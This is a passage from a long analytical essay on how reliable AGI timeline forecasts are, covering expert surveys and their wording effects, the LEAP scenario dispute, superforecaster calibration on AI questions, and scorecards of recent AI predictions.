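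The survey also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and their answers give a small reason to lean toward the earlier date. At a constant pace, the median answer implies that their areas would reach human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to 93. But this estimate is for individual areas, and the last area to reach human level could take much longer than the median one.

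### How the analysis changes the headline date

The year 2047 comes from a single forecast that Grace's team built from all the respondents' answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points, and then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski tested both steps on the 2023 data.

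Curve fitting mattered least. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a person's points but often not all three. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, which the fitted curve changed to 99.98%. Adamczewski informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. Yet the combined forecast hardly changed when he used curves that pass through all three points.

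Respondents' answers in years can't be averaged directly because a few people entered enormous numbers. In one format, the mean time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years. Averaging probabilities avoids this but hides differences between small ones. Forecasts of 1% and 10% average 5.5%, and if the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the average only drops to 5.05%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds would give 3.2% and 1.0% instead, but a single answer of 0% would pull the group's result to zero, and many respondents answered 0% or 100%. Adamczewski settled on the median probability for each year, though he had very low confidence that this was an improvement.

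His most consequential choice was to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers with equal weight, treating the questions as two ways of asking the same thing.

| Analysis of the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

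His rerun of the original method puts FAOL at 2110, six years before the published date. Pooling accounts for nearly all of the 26-year difference between 2047 and 2073, since his other changes barely affect the median year. The result is close to the geometric mean of 2070, but their closeness isn't independent confirmation, because both come from the same contradictory answers.

His method also makes the experts look more certain, even though it adds a second set of answers that contradicts the first. The probability of HLMI takes 79 years to rise from 20% to 80% in the original forecast, but only 55 in the pooled one. This happens because a median ignores how far away the extreme answers are. To keep readers from being misled, Adamczewski also shows how much individuals disagree. The middle half of respondents gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.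 The researchers don't seem to realize how divided they are. When the survey asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about HLMI's timing, only 10% said "a lot."

On FAOL, the answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. A median that falls between the clusters describes almost nobody's opinion, and it can move a long way when a few people switch clusters. The late dates also depend on extrapolation from fitted curves, because people in the fixed-years format gave probabilities only up to 50 years ahead, where the median was 10%. A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent the view that full automation may never happen. These problems help explain why the FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in one year.

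Adamczewski wanted a pooled figure partly because people who cite the survey choose between the HLMI and FAOL dates. He checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 results. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. The sample is small, but people who read about the survey secondhand will usually see only the earlier date, HLMI. Pooling would stop writers from picking the number they prefer, but the headline figure would not correspond to any question respondents answered.

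### What a listener can still use

Some conclusions from these surveys hold under every wording. In all four groups, the median respondent in 2023 thought human-level AI within ten years was unlikely. This doesn't give a reliable date, but it does show that the typical researcher, right or wrong, did not share the lab leaders' expectations. It therefore goes too far to ignore the surveys, as a purist might, on the grounds that answers depend so much on wording that expert opinion on the date is "undefined or unstable" and there is nothing to report. Adamczewski describes this argument without accepting it.

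Adamczewski makes the best case for a more moderate response, which is to widen the range. He would drop the median year from headlines and report that experts think full automation unlikely (20%) by 2048 and probable (80%) by 2103. His range could reasonably be wider. The geometric mean of the estimated waits is 47 years. Asking about tasks or jobs changes the estimate by a factor of about 2 in either direction, and the choice of question format changes it by about 1.4. If the two effects are independent, they combine to a factor of about 2.1, which gives a range of 22 to 101 years, or 2045 to 2124. This range covers only the uncertainty from wording, not uncertainty about AI itself.

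Widening the range is more honest, but it doesn't correct errors that are all in the same direction. If researchers underestimate AI under every wording, as they did in mathematics, a range widened equally on both sides is still centered on too late a date. A wider range does help a listener decide how much weight to give the survey relative to other sources, since doubling its likely error cuts its weight to a quarter.

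Grace partly addresses the problem by looking at changes over time. AI Impacts has kept almost all the questions identical in its four surveys, so any distortion from wording should affect each round similarly. If a wording always doubles the expected wait, it doesn't change the ratio between two rounds. The group asked about HLMI and the group asked about FAOL gave dates 69 years apart in 2023, but their expected waits had fallen by similar proportions since 2022. The wait fell from 38 to 24 years for HLMI (37%) and from 142 to 93 years for FAOL (35%).

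This is the most useful result in the series, but it may be partly luck. Between 2016 and 2022, the wait for HLMI fell by 16% while the wait for FAOL rose by 18%, so the same method gives no consistent direction for those six years. The 2023 round also invited authors from six venues instead of two, although the newcomers' opinions were similar. Learning that researchers cut their expected wait by a third doesn't give a listener a date without a starting estimate to apply it to. ChatGPT's release could also have changed the mood of the field more than the evidence justified.

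Others would trust only the answers about near-term tasks. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for reliable judgment support this, since researchers soon find out whether AI can fold laundry or build a website. These questions also have clearer endpoints than questions about "every occupation." But the format of the question affects these forecasts too, and Todd found that AI experts had underestimated progress even over the 18 months to October 2026. Forecasts about near-term tasks also don't show when AI will be able to do the last and hardest task.

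A sensible listener would combine these responses by giving very little weight to any single date, as in "experts expect AGI in 2047", and taking a shift in opinion seriously when it appears under both wordings. The fall between 2022 and 2023 appears under both, so it deserves attention.

### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

The LEAP panel's surveys have also had problems with wording. In an early wave in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "rapid" scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cancer cures independently. In the "slow" scenario, it handles about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists had to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030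 that each scenario best matched reality.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) makes two main objections. The first is that the slow scenario already assumed a great deal of progress, so panelists who expected less had no lower option, and the label "slow" could push their expectations upward. The second is that the institute misreported the results. Its *Introducing LEAP* originally stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, although the question had asked for a share of votes.

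The second objection was correct, because the same published number is compatible with beliefs that differ by a factor of eight. Suppose one panelist gives rapid progress a 5% chance. She expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, so her expected share is 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × 20, or 23%. Another panelist gives rapid progress a 40% chance, but expects 50% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. His expected share is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 5, also 23%.

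One of the panel's forecasters, David Mathers, told Bouchard that the result should change her mind about AGI by 2030. He then realized he had misunderstood what the question measured, and largely withdrew the advice. After further criticism from a blogger called titotal, the institute corrected its report in December 2025 to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid."

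The institute conceded less about the choice of scenarios. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, answered that "best matching" covers outcomes below the slow scenario and above the rapid one, and that panelists could understand this. Murphy said a longer list of scenarios would have tired them and made their answers worse. Asking about other panelists' votes also lets the institute reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. Murphy added that most LEAP questions are ordinary forecasts that anyone can check later.

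Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the institute, argued that the answers showed little sign of bias. If panelists had thought the slow scenario was wildly optimistic, they would have expected most votes to go to it, but they gave it only 28%. If the scenarios had misled them, their answers should also clash with their answers to other LEAP questions. Bouchard replied that the answers alone can't show whether the question was biased. A high share for "slow" could have been taken as a sign that panelists had seen past the wording, so any result could be used to dismiss the problem. Testing for bias requires a second version of the question, as a drug trial requires a control group. She pointed out that if the ESPAI had asked only about tasks, nobody could have known that asking about jobs would add 69 years.

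She was right that a control was needed. Tereick's comparison with other questions is a fair partial test, but those questions could share the same bias. Her view that the slow scenario was "extremely aggressive" has held up less well. In that scenario, scientific breakthroughs in 2030 would still be almost entirely the work of people, but AI had already gone beyond that in mathematics by September 2026. If the label did raise panelists' expectations, that now looks like the right direction, at least for mental work. This was luck, since a badly designed question could as easily have lowered them.

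LEAP's later question about AGI avoids part of the problem because panelists answer it with a probability. But that probability still depends on both their beliefs about AI and their beliefs about the panel.

### Whether forecasters and lab leaders would be more consistent

Researchers look especially confused partly because Grace's team tested them and published the results, while few others who give AGI dates have faced the same test. Generalist forecasters have practice with probabilities, so they should be less likely to give a 30% chance within 20 years when asked one way and 50% when asked another. They would still have to interpret words like "task" and "occupation," which practice with probabilities doesn't help with. Mathers's mistake shows that experienced forecasters can misread a question too.

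The most alarming example of a wording effect comes from a study the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, which asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X." Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace doubts that the effect would carry over to AI researchers, since it has appeared only once and researchers who have thought more about the risks don't give lower figures. Murphy sees it mainly as a problem of measuring very small probabilities. Both points make the result a poor guide to AGI dates, since most forecasters' probabilities of AGI by 2050 are far from zero. Murphy said LEAP would run and publish its own wording tests, which will be more informative because its panel includes superforecasters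 who answer the same questions as the experts.

Lab leaders can't be split into random groups, because there are too few of them and each speaks for himself. An interviewer could still ask one leader for the year by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and, some months later, for the probability that it arrives by the end of 2029. Amodei has come closest to answering in both formats. In February 2026 he gave a "country of geniuses" a 50% chance of arriving within one to three years and at least a 90% chance of arriving within ten, and those answers are consistent.

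Nobody has asked him the harder question, which is about jobs instead of tasks. Leaders usually predict when AI will have a particular ability, such as outperforming Nobel laureates, and seldom say when machines could do every occupation from electrician to chief executive. When researchers were asked about occupations instead of tasks, the dates they gave were almost four times as far away. A leader who first had to estimate when AI could replace his own lawyers, technicians and sales staff might also be less ready to say "two to three years".

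## What generalist forecasters' calibration is worth on AI

Superforecasters earned their title by giving accurate probabilities on hundreds of questions whose answers are now known, which no lab leader and few AI researchers have done. But most of those questions were about world politics and economics, and they usually concerned events less than a year away.

### How to score a probability

Forecasting tournaments usually rank people by the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, give the example of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. A forecaster who gave this a 40% chance scored 0.4², or 0.16, because Assad stayed. If he had fallen,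 the score would have been 0.6², or 0.36. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Some tournaments add the same amount for the opposite outcome, which doubles every score but changes nobody's rank.)

Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 0.21 for forecasting 70% and 0.30 for forecasting 100%. The score rewards information as well as calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning averages 0.21, while someone who could tell the wet days from the dry ones would score close to zero.

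The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The penalty is 0.69 for a 50% forecast, 2.30 for 10%, 4.61 for 1% and infinite for 0%. The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecaster who gave 1% from one who gave 0.01%, while the logarithmic score separates them clearly. This matters for AI because some of the worst misses were very low probabilities for things that happened.

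### How the Good Judgment Project found its superforecasters

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies, paid five university teams to compete at forecasting world events. The Good Judgment Project, to which Mellers and Tetlock belonged, won each year. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on more than 500 questions, such as who would be inaugurated as Russia's president in 2012 and whether the gap between Spanish and German bond yields would widen. According to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021), the questions concerned events from a few weeks to several months ahead.

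At the end of each year, the project named the most accurate 2% of volunteers superforecasters and put them in elite teams. If luck had produced their scores, they should have slipped back toward the average the next year. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they stayed highly accurate two years in a row. Luck can't explain results that lasted over so many questions, but their new teammates may have helped. The project also randomly assigned ordinary volunteers to work alone or in teams, and the teams did better every year.

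The best forecasters were good with numbers and willing to change their minds, and how often they revised their forecasts predicted accuracy better than any other behavior. Although people call them generalists, they also knew more about politics than the other volunteers. Their accuracy came partly from knowing something about the subjects they forecast, and the tournaments didn't test how they would do without that knowledge.

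### Did they beat the experts?

In November 2013 David Ignatius, a *Washington Post* columnist, wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. A 2015 study by Seth Goldstein, a program manager at IARPA, and three colleagues seemed to confirm this. It compared the Good Judgment Project's best method with a prediction market in which intelligence analysts bet on the same 139 questions. The project's forecasts were 34.7% more accurate than the market's.

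But the study did not test superforecasters separately. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the company Good Judgment, acknowledge that the winning forecasts came from a pool of ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and that there are no data on whether any individual superforecaster beat any individual analyst. Fewer than a fifth of the 139 questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so his 30% figure probably came from another source.

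The project's formula for combining forecasts also gave it an advantage that had little to do with who was forecasting. The formula weighted people with good records more heavily and pushed the combined probability toward 0 or 1. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the research consultancy Arb, found that the project's volunteers did about as well as the analysts when both groups traded in markets, and that the average volunteer did notably worse. Much of the 34.7% therefore came from a better way of combining forecasts. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler reply that a market of only superforecasters matched the winning formula the following year, which suggests it would have beaten the analysts too, but nobody ran the two markets side by side.

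The analysts may not have been experts on the questions they answered either. They chose their own questions, and a commenter on Arb's review pointed out that a specialist on the Horn of Africa might have been betting on the ruble.

Arb's reviewers were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public, but found surprisingly few studies that compared them with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. An unpublished study, the only one to compare a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, gave the forecasters an advantage of about 3%. According to *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, Metaculus users also appear to have outperformed infectious disease specialists on several COVID-19 questions. So practiced outsiders can match experts on short-range questions, and sometimes do better, but this evidence falls well short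 of showing that forecasters generally beat experts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared superforecasters with experts on questions closer to AGI in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* explains that they worked through four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons, with prizes for good arguments. Long-range questions, which extended to 2100, would resolve too late to award prizes for accuracy, so the institute rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

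The experts were unrepresentative of their fields. According to the institute's report, introduced in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 42% of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A commenter on that announcement cited dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Few of the experts specialized in AI, and only nine of those who did gave a date for the tournament's "advanced AI" milestone.

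The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The next table shows the probabilities each group gave to what AI went on to achieve.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
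| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Both scoring rules show how badly the two groups did on that question.

| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
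| Domain experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Someone who said 50% | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Each group scored more than three times as badly as a 50% forecast would have. The superforecasters' Brier score was only 14% worse than the experts', because both scores were near the maximum of 1. Their logarithmic score was 54% worse. The logarithmic gap reflects the ratio between the two forecasts, and the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability. Based on this question alone, someone who had trusted the two forecasts equally should now favor the experts' by 3.7 to 1.

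One miss doesn't prove poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives events a 2.3% chance will see about one in 43 of them happen. Four misses look much worse, since if the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500. But all four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so a single misjudgment could have caused every miss, and the chance of all four happening was much higher than those figures. The experts' lead on AI is evidence that they understood it better, though it comes from a few related questions and probably from a small group of people.

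Across all subjects, the groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Neither group's individual members beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Arb had been 95% confident that skilled forecasters beat simple models. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that the questions favored these rules, because many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The results are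 therefore little help in judging whether someone can spot a sudden change.

### Why good calibration may not carry over to AI

A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still be badly calibrated on one subject. Imagine someone who gives a 10% chance to each of 100 possible changes, 90 of them in politics and 10 in AI. Five of the political changes and five of the AI changes happen. That is ten of the hundred, so her overall calibration is perfect, even though half of the AI changes happened and she gave each a 10% chance. Her Brier score is 0.05 on politics and 0.41 on AI, but the combined score of 0.09 looks good.

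The usual method of the best forecasters could produce this pattern. The Good Judgment Project trained people to begin with several sets of similar past cases and check how often the event had occurred in each. For the Olympiad, one obvious set was past contests, in which no AI had won gold. Another was benchmarks that AI labs had decided to beat, many of which they beat within a few years. A forecaster needs to know something about AI to think of the second set, let alone give it more weight than the first. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023), written by the project's researchers, warns that for some kinds of extreme events the historical base rates are "deceptively calm."

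They also found that more than half of the accuracy gained from training, teamwork and elite teams came from reducing noise. Less noise helps when forecasters err in different directions, but if nearly all of them expect AI to progress too slowly, making their answers less scattered doesn't reduce that bias. This may be why skills that worked very well for forecasting elections were of little help with AI benchmarks.

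Some superforecasters also seem to have known little about how labs train models. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by 2024 was $35 million, while the experts' was $65 million. GPT-4 probably cost around $60 million, though estimates vary, and OpenAI had finished training it before the tournament closed. Outsiders couldn't have known about GPT-4, but anyone following the growth in training compute had reason to expect a run of that size. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that skill at superforecasting in one domain doesn't necessarily transfer to others.

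Long horizons create a different problem, because small yearly chances compound. A yearly chance of *f* becomes 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T* over *T* years, so 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. The XPT superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm AGI's existence by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. By the same formula, those answers imply a chance of about 0.13% a year until 2030, then 1.1% a year until 2050 and 2.3% a year after that. The more than eightfold rise after 2030 could reflect a considered view that AGI needed several more breakthroughs, but it is also what one would expect from people who had learned, on questions lasting a few months, that the near future usually resembles the present.

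Nobody could have taught them otherwise, since a forecast for 2050 gets no feedback until 2050. The evidence from other subjects is thin. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues) found that specialists beat generalists on nuclear proliferation but not on borders. Accuracy fell faster with distance on borders, where specialists had no short-range advantage. If AI resembles nuclear proliferation, technical knowledge deserves more weight at long range than the tie over all XPT subjects suggests. But the study had small samples and gave forecasters little time to think, so it is only a modest reason to add that weight.

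Superforecasters' answers about AGI were not fully consistent either. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100. The second probability can't be lower, because the period to 2100 includes the period to 2070. The experts made the same mistake by a wider margin, giving 16% and 10%, so practice with probabilities seems to reduce such contradictions without removing them. Similarly, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, by the end of 2072.

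### The case for their caution

The habits that hurt superforecasters on AI helped them on other technologies. Both they and the XPT experts expected too much progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, but the superforecasters were closer. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.60 million from the experts and 0.32 million from the superforecasters.

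One can fairly defend the superforecasters' caution, because most promised technologies arrive late or cost more than their inventors said, and a forecaster who discounts them all will do well on average. AI has a long history of failed predictions, which several XPT teams cited as a reason for later dates. If language models had stalled in 2023, the superforecasters' low numbers would now look wise. Criticizing them only for the technology that sped up means judging them on a case chosen after its outcome was known.

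That defence supports their overall reputation better than it supports their AGI dates. A forecaster's record on hydrogen is useful to someone asking about AGI only if the two technologies are similar in ways that matter. A cautious forecast can also predict change. When test scores have been rising every year, the cautious forecast could be that they will keep rising at the same rate. This was one of the simple rules that individual XPT participants failed to beat.

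It is unclear whether superforecasters have since corrected their view of AI. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks two years sooner than the experts did. But when Todd scored forecasts covering the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most.

Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, didn't foresee how quickly AI would improve even in his own field. In August 2025 he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and suspected they might be the wrong tool for the job. His assessment was probably right at the time, but a year later he had changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), he reports that AI programs held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. He now works with a company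 that makes such programs, so he has an interest in their success, but the leaderboard is public.

### Forecasters who also know AI

Arb's reviewers suggested replacing generalists with competent machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, though they were only 40% confident this would be better. Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters who have spent much more time on AI than most superforecasters have, comes fairly close to this idea. Its members did extremely well in Foretell, a tournament run by a Georgetown University research center. According to Arb's review, the team that included Misha Yagudin, one of the reviewers, had a relative Brier score four times better than the official "top forecasters" team.

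In January 2023 Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. It defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the questioner tries to expose the machine, against a top-5% human with access to experts. The XPT superforecasters gave probabilities of 1%, 20.5% and 74.8% that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by those years. The two groups' forecasts were close for 2100 but differed by a factor of 31 for 2030.

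Different definitions explain some of the gap. ChatGPT might too, since OpenAI released it a month after the XPT closed and almost two months before Samotsvety's forecast. But in a follow-up survey that ran from November 2022 to February 2023, the superforecasters still gave only a 13% chance that, by 2070, cheap AI would fully substitute for human labor or transform the economy as much. That is a harder standard, so the comparison is loose, but ChatGPT's release doesn't seem to have persuaded them.

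Samotsvety's members were interested in AI as well as knowledgeable about it. One of its leading members, Eli Lifland, also helped write *AI 2027* and the AI Futures Project's recent forecasts. Like the researchers who study AGI timing closely, its members may have been drawn to the subject by a belief in early AGI. So Samotsvety's general record is good evidence that its members handle probabilities well, but weaker evidence that they didn't already lean toward an early date for AGI.

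The same concern is harder to assess for Metaculus, because its users choose which questions to answer, and those who forecast AGI may differ from those who forecast elections. Metaculus forecasts did differ greatly from those of superforecasters. Hadshar compares forecasts as of October 31, 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Metaculus users expected a weak form of AGI in 2028 and a strong form in 2040. The XPT's definition of "advanced AI" was stricter than the weak form and looser than the strong one, so forecasters who agreed with Metaculus should have put it between those years. The median superforecaster said 2060 and the median AI expert said 2046.

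Definitions can't explain this gap, because the XPT groups gave later dates for an easier milestone, and neither can timing. Metaculus users must have known something the others didn't, been more inclined to believe in fast progress, or both. Some XPT teams argued that Metaculus leaned toward optimism on AI. But a commenter on the XPT announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus had both done unusually well in the writer Scott Alexander's yearly forecasting contest, and that both saw more danger from AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that the sample was tiny and that these forecasters move in the same circles.

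### Learning or selection

Forecasters who know a lot about AI often predict early AGI dates. What they learned may have persuaded them, or people who already expected AGI soon may have been more likely to learn about AI.

The XPT superforecasters spent four months debating with experts, but few people changed their minds, even with money on offer for persuading others. The spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while the spread among the experts grew by 35%. This counts somewhat against the idea that knowledge leads everyone to the same early date, because the superforecasters should have moved toward the experts' dates as they learned. But several participants doubted that much learning took place. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the topic in the meantime, and another thought comment threads were the wrong place for such complicated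 disagreements.

The Good Judgment Project's volunteers provide better evidence that learning about a subject improves forecasts of it, since those who knew more about politics forecast it more accurately. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes a similar pattern among people who specialize in forecasting AI. In Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical predictions mostly held up, while those about politics and culture mostly didn't. General forecasting talent should have helped with both, so the difference suggests that studying AI helped, although people remember this essay partly because it did so well.

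When AI progress is fast, forecasters who simply expect fast progress can look knowledgeable. Including questions about abilities that arrived late can distinguish them from forecasters who understand AI. In 2016, AI researchers expected robots to fold laundry sooner than they did, and AI to write good history essays later than it did. A forecaster who simply expects fast progress will give both a high probability, while one who understands AI should give the essay a high probability and the laundry a low one. Scoring Samotsvety, Metaculus users and superforecasters on a balanced set of such questions would show which of them understand AI.

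An experiment would be better still. The Good Judgment Project trained some volunteers in probability and not others, and the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11% a year. Researchers could randomly assign some superforecasters to a course on compute, benchmarks and how labs train their models, then compare them with the rest on AI questions a year later. Selection couldn't explain a difference, because the forecasters wouldn't choose whether to take the course.

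Researchers could also run the experiment on AI forecasting programs, using far more questions. They can give technical material on AI to one copy of a program, withhold it from another and compare their scores, though both copies will have been trained on plenty of opinion about AGI. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional Metaculus forecasters beat a team of the ten best programs by only 0.26 points per question, which could easily have been chance. Alexander says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that researchers still need to learn how the programs' success declines on less traditional kinds of question.

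Learning and selection probably both play a role. Knowledge of AI should help most in predicting what models will do over the next year or two, so on those questions forecasters who have it deserve more trust than equally skilled generalists. Their AGI dates deserve less extra trust, because their interest in AI could have shaped those dates before they studied it.

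## Whether being right about recent AI progress earns trust on AGI dates

People who expected AI to improve quickly in 2025 and 2026 were mostly closer to the truth than people who expected it to slow down. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, takes the idea of imminent superintelligence seriously partly because some of the people who hold it have "impressive forecasting records." Whether such a record is a reason to trust someone on AGI dates depends on how accurate the forecasts were, whether skill made them accurate, and whether the same skill helps predict when AGI will arrive.

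### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Todd compared how well four groups had predicted the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public had expected much too little progress, AI experts had come closer but still expected too little, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. His rule for the leaders is that whatever they expected within six months took six to eighteen months.

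The rule works better for claims about the next six months than for claims about AGI. If developments take up to three times as long as leaders predict, Hassabis's "two to three years" becomes two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. If they instead arrive up to a year late regardless of the horizon, the range is two to four years, ending in late 2030. Six-month claims can't show which is right because both allow a delay of up to a year, but on a three-year claim the first could mean a delay of six years.

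Todd started from his own March 2025 article on whether AGI would arrive by 2030, then added the LEAP panel's forecasts, the December 2024 survey of AI researchers and *AI 2027*, so his forecasts are not a random sample. Most of the errors he found were underestimates. He had expected AI to score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026, but it reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027* predicted annualized revenue of $38 billion for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

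A different choice of forecasts could have led to the opposite conclusion. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collects bold public statements, most of which predicted more progress than occurred. The programmer Victor Taelin, for example, offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025.

How forecasts are scored also matters. Aidan McLau, also in Taylor's collection, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. None did, so on a yes-or-no score he did worse than the typical AI researcher, who didn't expect such a result until about 2054. But OpenAI announced its solution about nine months after McLau's deadline, some 28 years before the researchers' date. Although McLau's forecast was wrong, it is the better guide to who understood the pace of progress.

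An older analysis by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Whether these forecasters look too cautious or too bold therefore depends on which questions a scorecard includes. To avoid this problem, evaluators have to settle on the questions before anyone knows the answers.

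### A survey with the questions fixed in advance

The website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mostly through posts on X and its newsletter, to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) did.

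| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
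| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with Cybench the main exception. Many respondents also gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On the benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained it, which is reasonable calibration, but on revenue only 58% did. Part of the revenue miss came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold.

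The near-perfect median on FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was around 30% too low before the announcement and around 10% too high after it, so pooling the two groups canceled some of the error.

Even so, this group's forecast of 40% for the end of 2025 was much better than Todd's. Forecasting several months later, he expected only 32% by the end of 2026. So the claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is true of LEAP's panelists and the researchers in the ESPAI, but not of AI enthusiasts forecasting benchmarks a year ahead. Their success covers only 2025, though, and some of Todd's biggest surprises came in 2026.

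### Optimists in a fast period

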